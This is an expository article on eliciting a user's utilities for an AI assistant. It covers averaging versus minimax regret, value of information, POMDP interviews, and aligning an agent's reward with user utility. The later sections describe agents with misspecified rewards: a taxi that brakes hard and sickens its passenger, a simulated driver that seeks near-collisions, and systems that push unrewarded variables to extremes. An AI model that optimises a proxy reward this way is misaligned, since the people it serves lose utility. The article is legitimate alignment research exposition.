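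Money sometimes makes candidate utility functions comparable. In one of Boutilier's examples, a program bids for four goods, and the price paid is subtracted from the utility of the goods won. On his scale, the price of a successful low, medium or high bid is 0.02, 0.05 or 0.1. A given price therefore reduces utility by the same amount under every candidate, so it serves as a common unit. The model is reasonable if the sums are small and the program knows the bidder's circumstances, but a fee of $100 can matter a great deal to one user and very little to another.

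### One user or many people

Economists face a similar problem when they compare utilities across people. If a policy helps one person and harms another, their preferences alone do not determine whether the gain exceeds the loss. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if individuals and society all satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and society follows any preference that all the individuals share, then society's preferences can be represented by a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem does not determine how large one person's unit of utility should be relative to another's.

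Harsanyi's argument applies in much the same way to an assistant if candidate utility functions take the place of individuals. If every candidate assigns a higher utility to one option than to another, the assistant has reason to choose the first. Together with Harsanyi's other conditions, this leads to a weighted sum over the candidates. The weight on candidate k is P_k a_k, the product of its probability and a multiplier. Data about earlier users can help to estimate P_k, but a_k cannot be determined from any record of choices between options.

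Candidate utility functions differ from members of a society because only one candidate describes the user. A bad booking for her does not benefit another candidate, so no question of fairness arises between them. Comparing candidates may also be easier than comparing people, because both candidates have the same income and the same meeting to attend. A sum of money is therefore a better measure for two descriptions of one traveller than for a rich traveller and a poor one.

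But the candidates may come from other people. When Chajewska and colleagues average over their prior, they average the utilities of women who each answered on her own scale. A travel company that books the same ticket for all its customers faces the social problem directly. Suppose it has 500 patient and 500 hurried customers. Each patient customer loses 0.2 in utility if the company books the flight, and each hurried customer loses 0.3 if it books the train. Adding up those losses requires different people's units of utility to be comparable, as does pooling many people's judgments to train an AI system.

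A related problem of calibration arises within a single utility function, and there the user's answers can solve it. Braziunas and Boutilier (2007), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, consider utility functions made up of several parts. In the additive form, each attribute has its own scale from 0 to 1, and the total is

u(x) = Σ λᵢ vᵢ(xᵢ)

where vᵢ is the user's value for attribute i on that scale and λᵢ is its weight. Questions about colour alone can determine the values of different colours but not how much colour matters compared with engine power. To find its weight, an interviewer describes a car with the best colour and everything else at its worst level. The user chooses between that car and a lottery over the best and worst cars available. In the earlier car example, where colour had weight 0.2, she would be indifferent if the lottery gave a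 chance of 0.2 of the best car.

Braziunas and Boutilier point out that earlier work on more general utility functions neglected this step. Comparing whole cars solves the problem because one person's preferences cover both attributes. The user cannot compare the patient candidate with the hurried one this way because at most one of them describes her preferences.

### Minimax regret

Averaging also needs probabilities for the candidates, and these may be hard to defend. Minimax regret does without them. The rule had long been used for decisions without known probabilities, but Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, say that decision analysts do not seem to have applied it to unknown utility functions. It starts from a set C of utility functions that are consistent with everything the assistant knows about the user. The regret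 of option d under a utility function u is the user's loss from getting d instead of her best option:

R(d, u) = max over d′ of EU(d′, u) − EU(d, u)

The assistant then finds the largest regret each option could have, and chooses the option for which this is smallest:

MR(d, C) = max over u in C of R(d, u)

d\* = the option d with the smallest MR(d, C)

If C contains only the patient and hurried candidates, the train has regret 0 for the patient one and 0.3 for the hurried one. The flight has regret 0.2 for the patient one and 0 for the hurried one. The assistant books the flight because its largest regret is 0.2, compared with 0.3 for the train.

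Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, explain the minimax regret rule by imagining an adversary who can pick any utility function that fits what the assistant knows. The assistant chooses the option that minimizes the regret this adversary can cause. They apply the rule to configuration problems, such as choosing a product whose features must satisfy constraints.

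C is often a range rather than a short list. Suppose the user's answers show only that her utility for a slow arrival lies between 0.5 and 0.95. The train does worst at the lower end, where its regret is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. The flight does worst at the upper end, where its regret is 0.95 − 0.7 = 0.25. The assistant now books the train. If another answer raises the lower limit to 0.75, the train's regret is zero throughout the range, so the assistant can be sure the train is the right choice.

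With many outcomes, Wang and Boutilier compare the options two at a time. Expected utility is linear in u, so if the user's answers put linear limits on the utilities, a linear program can find the largest possible advantage of a rival option over a given one. If each utility has only its own upper and lower limits, the program takes the upper limit for each outcome that the rival makes more likely and the lower limit for each outcome that it makes less likely.

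### Where the two rules disagree

Choosing the option with the highest average utility also minimizes average regret, because the expected utility of the user's best option under each candidate utility function doesn't depend on what the assistant books. Minimax regret is based only on the largest regret, regardless of how probable it is.

Suppose the user is patient with probability 0.8. The train's average utility is now 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80, against 0.70 for the flight, so the train is better on average. Its average regret is also lower, at 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 against 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for the flight. The flight is still the choice under minimax regret, because its largest regret is 0.2, for a patient user, while the train's is 0.3, for a hurried one.

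Neither rule avoids the scale problem. Regret is a difference between two expected utilities under the same candidate, so adding a constant to that candidate's utilities leaves it unchanged, but multiplying them changes it. Doubling the patient candidate's utilities raises the regret of the flight from 0.2 to 0.4, above the train's 0.3, so the assistant changes its booking.

| Probability that the user is patient | Patient candidate's scale | Averaging | Minimax regret |
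|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 to 1 | Flight | Flight |
| 0.8 | 0 to 1 | Train | Flight |
| 0.5 | 0 to 2 | Train | Train |
| 0.1 | 0 to 2 | Flight | Train |

The last row shows a weakness of minimax regret. If a patient user is improbable, averaging limits the damage from exaggerating the scale of her utilities, because it multiplies them by a low probability. Minimax regret counts her losses in full however improbable she is. Wang and Boutilier use the same 0-to-1 scale as the averaging models and assume known best and worst outcomes for their questions, so their method needs the same defence of that scale.

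Some rules avoid comparing the candidates' units. One discards an option only if every candidate ranks some other option above it. Wang and Boutilier describe earlier work on imprecise utilities that identifies the options that survive such comparisons and often continues to narrow down the utility function until one option is provably best. In the travel example both tickets survive, so this rule doesn't determine which one the assistant should book. Another rule selects the ticket that is most likely to be the user's favourite. If she is patient with probability 0.55, this rule selects the train, even though a hurried user would lose 0.3 from a mistake and a patient user only 0.2. Comparing those losses assumes a common unit, so an assistant that rejects such comparisons cannot take the size of the losses into account.

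### Choosing between averaging and minimax regret

Averaging makes better use of good data. If 80% of similar travellers are patient, booking the train loses 0.06 per user on average, and booking the flight loses 0.16. But if that estimate is wrong and only half are patient, the train loses 0.15 on average and the flight loses 0.10. Averaging also permits large losses for unusual users, as happened to one woman in the prenatal experiment.

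Minimax regret instead guarantees that the user loses no more than the calculated maximum, as long as her true utility function is in C and the scale is sound. This maximum never rises as the assistant learns more, because each answer can only remove utility functions from C. Average regret, however, can rise after a surprising answer. For example, if the assistant assigns probability 0.1 to the user being patient, booking the flight has an average regret of 0.02. An answer that raises the probability to 0.5 raises the average regret to 0.10.

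The guarantee depends on which utility functions the designer puts in C. In the earlier example with a range from 0.5 to 0.95, the assistant booked the train. Adding one candidate who values a slow arrival at 0.1 would raise the train's largest regret to 0.6 and change the booking to the flight, even if such users are one in a thousand. The guarantee is worthless to a user whose true utility function is missing from C. Wang and Boutilier treat each answer as a firm limit on the user's utility, so a careless answer can remove her true function. Boutilier's probabilistic model allows for mistaken answers, because each answer makes some utility functions less likely without ruling them out.

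Braziunas and Boutilier recommend minimax regret when information about the distribution of utility functions is hard to obtain. This makes sense for a new service with no earlier users, or where a large loss to one person would be unacceptable. Averaging is better when the assistant has a reliable sample of similar users and makes many small decisions. In either case, the assistant can test whether its decision depends on the uncertain scale. In the travel example, if the two candidates are equally likely, both rules book the flight as long as the patient candidate's unit is worth less than 1.5 times the hurried candidate's. If the designer can't rule out a larger ratio, the assistant would do better to ask the user whether she prefers a slow arrival to the lottery at p = 0.7, because a truthful answer determines which booking she prefers, whatever the scale.

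## Deciding when to ask the user and what to ask

One truthful answer can settle which ticket the user wants, but a question takes up her time and patience. The assistant decides whether to ask by comparing that burden with how much it expects the answer to improve its choice. Decision analysts call this expected improvement the value of information, a measure that goes back to a 1966 paper by Ronald Howard.

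### What an answer is worth

Suppose again that the user is equally likely to be patient or hurried. Without asking, the assistant books the flight, which has an expected utility of 0.70. If it first asks whether she prefers a slow arrival to the lottery at p = 0.7, a patient user says yes and gets the train, with a utility of 0.9, while a hurried user says no and gets the flight, with a utility of 0.7. The expected utility is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.80, so the question is worth asking if being asked reduces the user's utility by less than 0.10.

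For any question q with possible answers r, the value of information is

VOI(q) = Σ P(r) × max over d of E[EU(d, u) | r] − max over d of E[EU(d, u)]

The first term is the value of the best option after each answer, averaged over the possible answers. The second is the value of the best option now. The difference is never negative, because the assistant can always ignore an answer, and it is zero if the same option stays best whatever the user replies.

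Wrong answers reduce the value of asking. If one answer in ten is wrong, a yes raises the probability that the user is patient only to 0.9, so the train is worth 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85. After a no, the assistant books the flight as before. The average is 0.775, and the question is worth 0.075. If four answers in ten are wrong, the question is worth nothing, because a yes raises the probability only to 0.6, where the two tickets are worth the same.

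The value of asking also depends on what the assistant believes beforehand. If nine in ten travellers are hurried, a truthful answer improves the booking by 0.2 for one user in ten, so it is worth 0.02 on average. An assistant that deducts 0.05 for each question would never ask in this population.

Comparing an answer's value with the burden of getting it requires a common scale. At even odds, doubling the patient candidate's utilities raises the value of a truthful answer from 0.10 to 0.15. Once the user answers truthfully, the scale no longer affects the booking, but the decision to ask still depends on the scale.

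### The adaptive interview

Ha and Haddawy (1997), in *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models*, had already let the decision problem guide the interview. They looked for conditions on the unknown utility function under which a plan is provably not the best, and collected utilities a few at a time. Chajewska and colleagues put a probability density over the user's utilities, which let them calculate what each question was worth. Their program repeats four steps:

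1. Find the best strategy for the current density, using mean utilities.
2. Estimate the user's expected loss if the interview stops here. If it is below a threshold, recommend the strategy and stop.
3. Otherwise, ask the question with the highest value of information.
4. Update the density with the answer and go back to the first step.

The program estimates the expected loss in step 2 by drawing utility functions at random from the density, solving the decision problem for each one and averaging the losses. In the travel example, the flight has an expected loss of 0.10, which is also the value of the truthful answer. The two figures agree because the expected loss equals the value of learning the user's utility function completely. No series of questions can be worth more than that, so a low expected loss is a good reason to stop asking questions.

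Chajewska and colleagues proved that in step 3 the adaptive program needs to consider only a few values of p for each outcome's gamble, even though p can take any value between 0 and 1. The program usually moves to a different outcome after each answer, whereas an ordinary standard gamble stays with one outcome and varies p until the user is indifferent.

To see why, suppose the assistant thinks that the utility of a slow arrival could lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.9, with every value equally likely. The mean is 0.65, so it would book the flight. It can ask whether the utility is above some value p:

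| p | Chance of a yes | Mean utility after a yes | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.700 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.750 | 0.0300 |
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.775 | 0.0375 |
| 0.70 | 0.4 | 0.800 | 0.0400 |
| 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.850 | 0.0300 |

The best question is at 0.7, where the train and the flight tie. It is better than the question at 0.65, even though that one splits the possibilities in half. If the assistant asks at 0.65, users whose utility lies between 0.65 and 0.7 answer yes and get the train when the flight would suit them better. Asking at 0.7 instead gets those users the flight and changes nothing for anyone else.

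The general proof works the same way. Plotted against the utility of one outcome, a strategy's expected utility is a straight line whose slope is the probability of that outcome under the strategy. Two such lines cross at most once. If the answers to a question lead to two different strategies, moving the question to the point where their lines cross gives more users the better of the two. The program may then find a better strategy for one of the answers, which raises the value further.

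If n strategies are each best for some value of the utility, at most 2n − 1 points need checking. Chajewska and colleagues showed that n is never larger than the number of nodes in the decision tree, even though the total number of strategies grows exponentially with the size of the tree.

The proof assumes that utilities for different outcomes are independent, or at least that the mean of the others changes linearly with the one learned, as in a Gaussian. This assumption no longer holds exactly once an answer rules out part of the Gaussian. The program therefore uses an approximate density to choose questions and the correct density to decide when to stop. A poor approximation can lead it to ask unnecessary questions, but not to stop too early.

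On the prenatal model, the program asked an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions at the looser threshold and 5.9 to 9.0 at the stricter one, depending on the mother's age. The longest interview at either threshold took 16 questions. Even with so few answers, the average loss at the looser threshold was comparable to that of the 1998 classification method of Chajewska and colleagues, and at the stricter threshold it was substantially lower. The predicted loss was usually higher than the actual loss, so the program tended to ask more questions than necessary.

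The questions were also fairly easy to answer. People make most of their mistakes when p is close to the value at which they are indifferent, and the values of p the program chose were on average 0.21 away from that value over 20 questions. If a user's indifference value is close to a point where two strategies tie, a mistake reduces her utility only slightly. For example, a traveller who values a slow arrival at 0.69 may well give the wrong answer at 0.7, but taking the train would then give her only 0.01 less utility.

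These tests used utilities that the women had stated in an earlier study, so nobody took the shorter interview. They show how few answers the calculation needs if the answers are consistent with the recorded utilities. Chajewska and colleagues suggested subtracting a penalty for mental effort from the value of each question, though their own stopping rule doesn't include one. The penalty could, for example, be higher near the indifference point and lower for a second question in a row about the same outcome.

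### When no single answer changes the choice

The program uses a "myopic" rule, which looks only one question ahead. This rule can fail when it would take several answers to change the assistant's decision.

Suppose the user comes from the population where nine in ten travellers are hurried, and one answer in ten is wrong. The assistant asks whether the user prefers a slow arrival to the lottery at 0.7, and may rephrase the question and ask again.

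| Yes answers in a row | Probability that she is patient | Expected utility of the train | Better booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.45 | Flight |
| One | 0.5 | 0.65 | Flight |
| Two | 0.9 | 0.85 | Train |

A single answer never changes the booking, so by the one-step calculation the question is worth nothing. But the assistant could plan to ask again after a yes. The chance of a yes is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. A yes makes the odds even, and at even odds the next question is worth 0.075, as before, so the plan is worth 0.18 × 0.075 = 0.0135. It takes 1.18 questions on average, so it is worthwhile if each question reduces the user's utility by less than about 0.011. This assumes that the two errors are independent. If the user misunderstands the question both times, her second yes adds no information.

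With every question valued at zero, an assistant that asks only when the value of the best question outweighs the burden of asking it would stop at once. Chajewska and colleagues' loop could continue if its threshold were below the expected loss of 0.02, but it would have no basis for choosing a question.

Boutilier built a case in which this happens even when every answer is truthful. Six outcomes form a ring. Each of six risky decisions gives one of two neighbouring outcomes with equal probability, and a safe decision always gives a seventh outcome. The user values both outcomes in one neighbouring pair at 0.9 to 1 and the other four at 0 to 0.1. Each of the six pairs is equally likely to be the one she likes. She values the safe outcome at 0.7 to 0.8.

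If we take the middle of each range, every risky decision starts with an expected utility of 0.35, compared with 0.75 for the safe one. If she confirms that she likes a particular outcome, two pairs remain possible, and the best risky decision rises to 0.725. This is still below 0.75, so an assistant using the one-step rule asks nothing and picks the safe decision. A good sequence of questions would identify the pair after two or three truthful answers (2.67 on average) and raise the expected utility to 0.95. With Boutilier's penalty of 0.02 per question, the assistant would lose about 0.05 by asking and gain 0.20 from the better decision.

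### The interview as a POMDP

Boutilier's remedy was to treat the whole interview as one sequential decision problem, a POMDP in which the hidden state is the user's utility function. The state never changes, because in this model asking about her preferences does not alter them. At each step, the assistant can either ask a query or make a decision. A query carries a penalty and brings an answer that is wrong with a known probability. A decision ends the process and earns the expected utility of the chosen option under her true utility function.

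The belief state is the density P over utility functions. Its value V(P) is the larger of two quantities, the value of the best decision now and the value of the best query:

- Deciding on d is worth EU(d, P), the expected utility of d averaged over P.
- Asking whether the utility of outcome i is above l is worth −c + γ Σ P(r) V(P_r), where c is the cost of the query, γ is the discount factor and P_r is the density after answer r.

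V also appears in the value of a query, so that value accounts for any useful questions the assistant could ask later. The same comparison determines when to stop asking, so the designer doesn't need a separate threshold. In the travel example with even odds, one wrong answer in ten and no discounting, the assistant should ask once and then book if the penalty per question is 0.02. If the penalty is 0.01, it should ask a second question whichever answer it gets to the first.

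With two candidate utility functions, the belief state is a single number and the calculation is short. In Boutilier's general problem, each of n outcomes can have any utility between 0 and 1, so there are infinitely many states and infinitely many queries. The standard methods for solving POMDPs don't work because they rely on a finite set of states, for which the value function V is piecewise linear, and here V has no convenient formula. The belief state also becomes more complicated with every noisy answer. If it starts as one uniform or Gaussian density, an answer about p splits it into a part above p and a part below, with different weights, and after ten answers there can be 1,024 parts.

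Boutilier represented beliefs as mixtures of uniform densities, each with an upper and a lower limit for every outcome. For each outcome, he approximated the value of a query by a quadratic function of those limits and the query point l. The program trained these functions by drawing belief states and queries at random, estimating each query's value by looking one step ahead with the current approximation, and adjusting the weights to match. This training took place before the assistant was used, so during the interview it only had to evaluate the functions and drop parts of the belief state that had become very improbable.

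He computed these values only for single parts of a mixture. To value a query for the whole mixture, he averaged its values for the parts, which can overrate the query. For example, if the two parts are the patient and the hurried candidate, an assistant that knew which one was right would earn 0.9 or 0.7, so the shortcut values every query at 0.80, less the cost. But a question at l = 0.2 is useless, because both kinds of user prefer a slow arrival to that lottery and would give the same answer. The assistant would still book the flight afterwards, which is worth 0.70.

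In his smallest test, with four outcomes and six decisions, the approximate values differed by about 2.5% on average from those after one more step of calculation. The main part of the training took about 3.3 hours on a 933 MHz computer, while choosing an action during an interview took a few hundredths of a second. With 20 outcomes and 30 decisions, each step of the main training took nearly eight times as long, but the approximation remained reasonable. On the ring problem, the program learned sensible sequences of actions. For example, if the user likes the sixth outcome, it asks about the fifth, and if she likes that too, it chooses the gamble between them.

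Boutilier called these results preliminary. The 2.5% measures the approximation's internal consistency, not how well users fare. The program generally asked few questions, but it often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions, and it sometimes kept asking after it had enough information to decide. He blamed these problems on the looseness of the approximation. Averaging over the parts of a mixture may also have contributed, since it can give a useless question a positive value.

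Planning several questions ahead still takes a lot of computation. *Characterizing EVOI-Sufficient k-Response Query Sets in Decision Problems* (EVOI stands for "expected value of information") shows that choosing a tree of questions n levels deep, with k answers to each, reduces to choosing one question with kⁿ answers. Planning ten yes-or-no questions ahead is then equivalent to choosing a single question with 1,024 possible answers. According to *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies* (2025), one-step rules are common in problems of this kind because optimal plans are hard to find.

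The published tests give little reason to avoid one-step rules altogether. The one-step program did well on the prenatal problem, which came from medical practice, whereas Boutilier designed the ring problem to defeat it. A sensible compromise is to use the one-step rule by default and look further ahead when every question appears worthless but the expected loss is still high.

### Asking without probabilities

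An assistant that uses minimax regret can guarantee that the regret of its recommendation won't exceed the largest value possible under the set C. It has no probabilities with which to average over answers, so it looks for questions whose answers would lower that maximum. Wang and Boutilier compared three ways of scoring questions, all of which look one step ahead.

A small extension of the travel example shows how they differ. Suppose there are two slow trains, one along the coast and one through the valley, and the user's utility for each could be from 0.4 to 0.9. The flight is worth 0.7. The largest possible regret from choosing the flight is 0.2, because either train might be worth 0.9. The largest possible regret from choosing either train is higher. The assistant can ask whether one train's utility is above some value p.

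| Rule | How it scores a question | What it does here |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin improvement | By the less helpful answer | Scores every question 0 and stops |
| Maximum average improvement | By the plain average of both answers | Asks about the coast train at 0.9, again and again |
| Maximum expected improvement | By the average weighted by the chance of each answer | Asks about the coast train at 0.8 |

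Maximin improvement stalls because a no would leave the flight's largest regret at 0.2. Even if the coast train turns out to be poor, the valley train could still be worth 0.9. Maximum average improvement gives half the weight to a yes at 0.9, which would be very informative but cannot occur when 0.9 is the upper limit. The user says no, the assistant learns nothing, and the same question ranks highest again.

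Weighting each answer by its probability avoids both problems. If all utilities in the range are equally likely, a question at 0.8 has a one-in-five chance of a yes. A yes would let the assistant book the coast train with a largest regret of 0.1, so the expected improvement is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Wang and Boutilier proved that this rule finds a question with positive expected improvement whenever the largest regret is above zero.

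The rule reintroduces probabilities, but only to choose questions. A wrong distribution can lengthen the interview but doesn't weaken the guarantee, which still depends only on C.

They tested the rules on a bidding problem with three goods, 27 possible decisions and 8 outcomes, using 40 randomly drawn utility functions to simulate users. With maximum expected improvement, the average guarantee fell below 0.1 within 20 questions and to about 0.04 after 40. The user's actual loss was much smaller than the guarantee, below 0.1 after five questions and close to zero within 20. With maximum average improvement, the guarantee was still 0.18 after 40 questions, which was worse than asking at random. Maximin improvement stalled after at most five questions, when the average guarantee was 0.8 and the actual loss was 0.3.

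In another test, a program chose flights from Toronto to San Francisco for users who cared about delays, missed connections, the trip to the hotel and losing their room. When the simulated users had similar preferences and the program had a rough distribution of those preferences, it found the best flight for every user within four questions. It reduced regret very quickly even with a uniform distribution, which did not describe these users.

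Products with many features need far more questions. Boutilier and colleagues tested a car-rental problem with about 62 billion possible configurations and a house-buying problem with about 48 million. They asked whether the value of one part of the utility function, such as a large yard combined with a fence, was above the midpoint of its current range.

The obvious approach is to ask about the parameter with the widest range, but this offers only a weak guarantee. The house-buying problem has 160 parameters, so 160 questions are enough to halve the bound on regret, and halving it again can take another 160. Many of those questions concern combinations of features that no available house has.

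Their "current solution" strategy considers only the product the assistant would recommend now and the rival that an adversary would pick to make that recommendation look as bad as possible. The assistant asks about the part of either product whose utility has the widest range of possible values. If the answer raises the lower limit for the recommended product or lowers the upper limit for the rival, the gap between them shrinks. In the car-rental problem, the strategy reduced the largest regret from 18% of the maximum utility to under 2% in 80 questions and to almost zero within 160. In the house-buying problem, it reduced regret from 40% to under 5% in about 120 questions.

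The calculation took 83 seconds per question for car rental. With a five-second limit, the questions were virtually as good. Another strategy, based on the product with the highest possible utility and the one with the highest guaranteed utility, took a tenth of a second and did nearly as well.

These interviews are much longer than the prenatal ones, partly because their goal is a low maximum regret, which is harder to reach than a low average loss. Wang and Boutilier's results suggest that the recommendation is often good long before the assistant can prove it. A consumer service could reasonably stop asking sooner. Boutilier and colleagues consider 160 questions more suitable for high-stakes purchases.

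Longer interviews are also riskier, because a single wrong answer can void the guarantee. Boutilier and colleagues simulated users who never made mistakes. If users answered wrongly 3% of the time, as in Boutilier's POMDP tests, and their errors were independent, they would have less than a 3% chance of answering 120 questions without a mistake.

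## Building a reward function that agrees with the user's utility

A user's answers help an assistant only if its description of the world includes the features those answers depend on. The assistant that represents only whether the traveller attends or misses the meeting books the train for everybody. If a missed meeting has a reward of 0 and attendance a reward of r, the train scores r and the flight 0.7r, so the train scores higher for any positive r. The hurried user will keep getting the wrong ticket until the designer adds a feature for the time of arrival.

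Shapiro and Schachter studied such repairs in general in their paper for AAAI's 2002 symposium *Safe Learning Agents*. They identified conditions that a user needs before she can trust a device that perceives the world differently from her, and proved that a designer can always create these conditions. The proof comes from Shapiro's 2001 doctoral thesis. Shapiro and Gervasio give the definitions and main steps in a summary, *Adaptive Interfaces for Value-Driven Agents* (2003).

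### Structural and functional alignment

Let y be the situation as it matters to the user, and u(y) her utility for it. Let x be the situation as the assistant perceives it, and R(x) the reward the designer assigns to it.

Structural alignment is the condition that the assistant can affect the user's utility only through features that its own reward function includes. Shapiro and Gervasio describe it as a conditional independence relation. To someone who already knows x, learning which option d the assistant chose gives no further information about the user's utility. For expected utilities, this means that

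E[u(y) | x, d] = E[u(y) | x] for every option d

Functional alignment is the condition that the option with the highest expected reward for the assistant is always the one the user would prefer.

A structurally aligned assistant can still choose badly if, for example, its features include the time of arrival but its reward for a slow arrival is wrong for this user. An assistant without structural alignment can choose well by luck. The one whose features record only whether the user attends books the right ticket for the patient user, but it would also choose a two-day coach journey over the train if the coach were slightly more certain to arrive in time.

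### From utility to reward

The designer reaches functional alignment in two steps:

1. Give the assistant features that stand in for some of what determines the user's utility, until structural alignment holds.
2. For each situation x that the assistant can perceive, set the reward to the user's expected utility in the corresponding situations y, so that R(x) = E[u(y) | x] = Σ P(y | x) u(y).

A short calculation shows why this works. The expected reward of an option d is

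E[R(x) | d] = Σ P(x | d) E[u(y) | x] = Σ P(x | d) E[u(y) | x, d] = E[u(y) | d]

The middle equality is structural alignment. The last expression is the user's own expected utility for option d, so the assistant and the user rank all the options the same way.

The second step combines the probabilities P(y | x) with the utilities u(y). The probabilities describe how the situations the assistant perceives usually turn out for the user, and a designer can estimate them from data. The utilities have to come from the user, for instance through standard gambles, so the construction starts with a known utility function, which is what the interviews in the earlier models produce. If the designer uses a population's average utilities instead, the assistant acts on those averages, so the patient user among hurried travellers still gets a flight.

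### Two ways to brake

Suppose a driverless taxi takes the user to the station, and the only relevant thing it perceives is the gap to the car in front. It can brake gently, which leaves a safe gap with probability 0.95, or hard, which leaves one with probability 0.99. Otherwise the gap is dangerously short, which has utility 0. A safe gap has utility 1 if the user feels well but only 0.4 if she feels ill, and hard braking makes her ill.

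The designer must choose one reward for a safe gap. If half of the safe gaps in his records followed gentle braking and half followed hard braking, the expected utility of a safe gap is 0.7.

| | Gentle braking | Hard braking |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a safe gap | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| User's utility if the gap is safe | 1 | 0.4 |
| User's expected utility | 0.95 | 0.396 |
| Expected reward, gap only | 0.665 | 0.693 |
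| Expected reward, gap and deceleration | 0.95 | 0.396 |

When the taxi's reward depends only on the gap, the taxi brakes hard and the passenger loses more than half her utility. Changing the reward for a safe gap cannot help, because hard braking produces safe gaps more often.

The designer's records must also come from drivers who behave like those the taxi meets, or the reward won't accurately forecast the passenger's utility. If the designer had studied only gentle drivers, he would have set the reward for a safe gap at 1, which is correct for those drivers. The taxi would then brake hard, and its expected reward would be 0.99, while the passenger's expected utility would be 0.396.

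Adding the car's deceleration to x fixes this. A safe gap after weak deceleration now has a reward of 1, and one after strong deceleration has a reward of 0.4, so the taxi brakes gently without needing a sensor for nausea. Deceleration doesn't have to predict nausea perfectly. If strong deceleration makes the passenger ill 80% of the time and weak deceleration 10% of the time, the rewards become 0.52 and 0.94, and the taxi still makes the right choice. But this relies on braking style affecting her only through the gap and the deceleration. If the taxi can also swerve, and swerving makes her ill, the reward needs another feature.

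### Why a solution always exists

Shapiro and Gervasio argue that a designer can always find a complete set of features, because x can, if necessary, contain every action the assistant takes and every observation it makes. Structural alignment then holds automatically, since an assistant can affect the user only through its actions, which x already includes. For example, the designer could add "braked hard" to the taxi's features even if the taxi had no accelerometer.

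This solution can require an enormous number of assessments. Ten yes-or-no features describe 1,024 situations, and each one needs its own reward. If the order of actions matters and the assistant has six to choose from at each of ten steps, there are more than 60 million sequences. Shapiro and Gervasio concede that the assessment problem can become quite large without good stand-in features, and say they were looking for ways to reduce the effort. An additive reward would need only about one number per feature, but if the user's preferences interact, the same risk arises as in an interview.

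In return, the designer gets what Shapiro and Gervasio call the "be all you can be" guarantee. An aligned agent will do everything it can to maximise the user's utility. The designer knows this before the agent starts to learn from its environment, so he doesn't have to predict what it will learn to do.

The guarantee ensures that the assistant works toward the user's utility, but not that it does so well. A taxi with worn brakes or a poor camera may serve its passenger badly even if it does everything it can for her. Shapiro and Schachter ended their paper with distinctions that help a user rank the quality of behaviour she can expect from an agent. The guarantee holds only if the assessed rewards are correct and the assistant finds the behaviour that maximises them. Shapiro proved that his learning algorithm converges under common assumptions about Markov processes.

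A reward function may not be able to represent everything a person wants from a long series of decisions. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) contrasts the claim that reward maximisation can fully describe human preferences with newer work that disputes it under specific formal definitions. If the claim is false, the calculation above still holds for a single choice, but there may be no correct reward for the designer to assign at each step.

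### One driving skill, four reward functions

Shapiro's practical work used Icarus, a programming language for agents that learn. It rests on what he and Pat Langley called the separation hypothesis, that designers should encode the actions an agent may take separately from its preferences among them. Chess programs have long worked this way, with fixed rules for legal moves and a numerical function for judging positions.

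Shapiro and Langley (2002), in *Separating Skills from Preference*, tested the idea on a simulated three-lane freeway, an endless loop with several hundred cars. The one car that could learn sensed the six surrounding cars, the distances ahead and behind, its own target speed and whether a lane change was safe. It could speed up or slow down by two miles per hour, cruise, move left, move right or make an emergency stop.

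An Icarus program determined which of these actions the car could consider. On every cycle, it checked a list of conditions in order. If a collision was imminent, the car made the emergency stop. If a slower car was ahead, it could cruise, slow down or change lanes, but not speed up. Otherwise it moved towards its target speed, then reacted to any faster car behind, and cruised if nothing else applied. When the program allowed several actions, the car took the one with the highest estimated future reward. It learned these estimates from experience.

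The researchers gave four copies of the car the same program and different reward functions:

| Driver | What the reward encouraged | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Airport | Staying near the target speed | Short following distance |
| Safe | Long times to impact, ahead and behind | Longest following distance, largest deviation from target speed |
| Goldfish | No speeding up, slowing down or changing lanes | Shortest following distance, fewest lane changes in front of faster cars |
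| Reckless | Near misses and staying near the target speed | Sought out potential collisions |

The goldfish driver is named after an imaginary fishbowl that must not spill. It ended up close to other cars because a driver who avoids changing speed tends to get gradually closer to the car in front.

The reckless driver would have earned the most reward by driving straight at other cars, but the program's emergency stop took effect before it had any choice. Shapiro and Gervasio conclude that designers can write reward functions for Icarus agents without constraints, since the reward matters only where the program leaves a choice. This leaves part of the work to whoever writes the program. A rule against speeding up behind a slower car applies to every user, including one who wants to speed up before overtaking. The "be all you can be" guarantee covers only what the program permits.

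A second experiment compared this structured program with a "flat" one that allowed every feasible action in every situation. The flat version contained over 20,000 pairs of situations and actions, and the structured version contained 24. The structured car learned about 100 times faster. The researchers had expected it to do slightly worse in the long run because it had fewer options, but it was still ahead after 250,000 rounds of learning. Having fewer options could also reduce the time needed for assessment. Interviewers in the prenatal study assessed ten outcomes an hour. At that rate, if a designer had to ask for a separate judgment about every pair, the flat version would take over 2,000 hours and the structured one less than two and a half.

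These experiments show that changing only the reward can produce very different drivers. They don't test the alignment procedure, because the researchers wrote the four reward functions themselves and no passenger stated any utilities.

### Rewards that omit something the user values

A driver can perform badly on a feature that its reward leaves out. Of the four drivers, the safe driver, whose reward ignored speed, strayed furthest from its target speed, and the goldfish driver, whose reward ignored safety, left the smallest gap.

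The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the general pattern informally in a passage that appears in Duck of Minerva's *the value alignment problems problem* (2017). If an objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, he wrote, the system will often set the others to extreme values. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) proved a theorem about when this must happen and how much utility the user can lose as a result.

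Their model describes the world by L attributes that the user cares about. The designer can put only J of them in the reward, with J less than L, because it is impractical to list everything people value. The assistant then changes the world step by step to increase that reward. The result depends on these conditions:

- The user's utility U is continuous, and more of any attribute is always better for her.
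- Resources are limited. States are feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and rises with every attribute, so at the limit more of one attribute means less of another.
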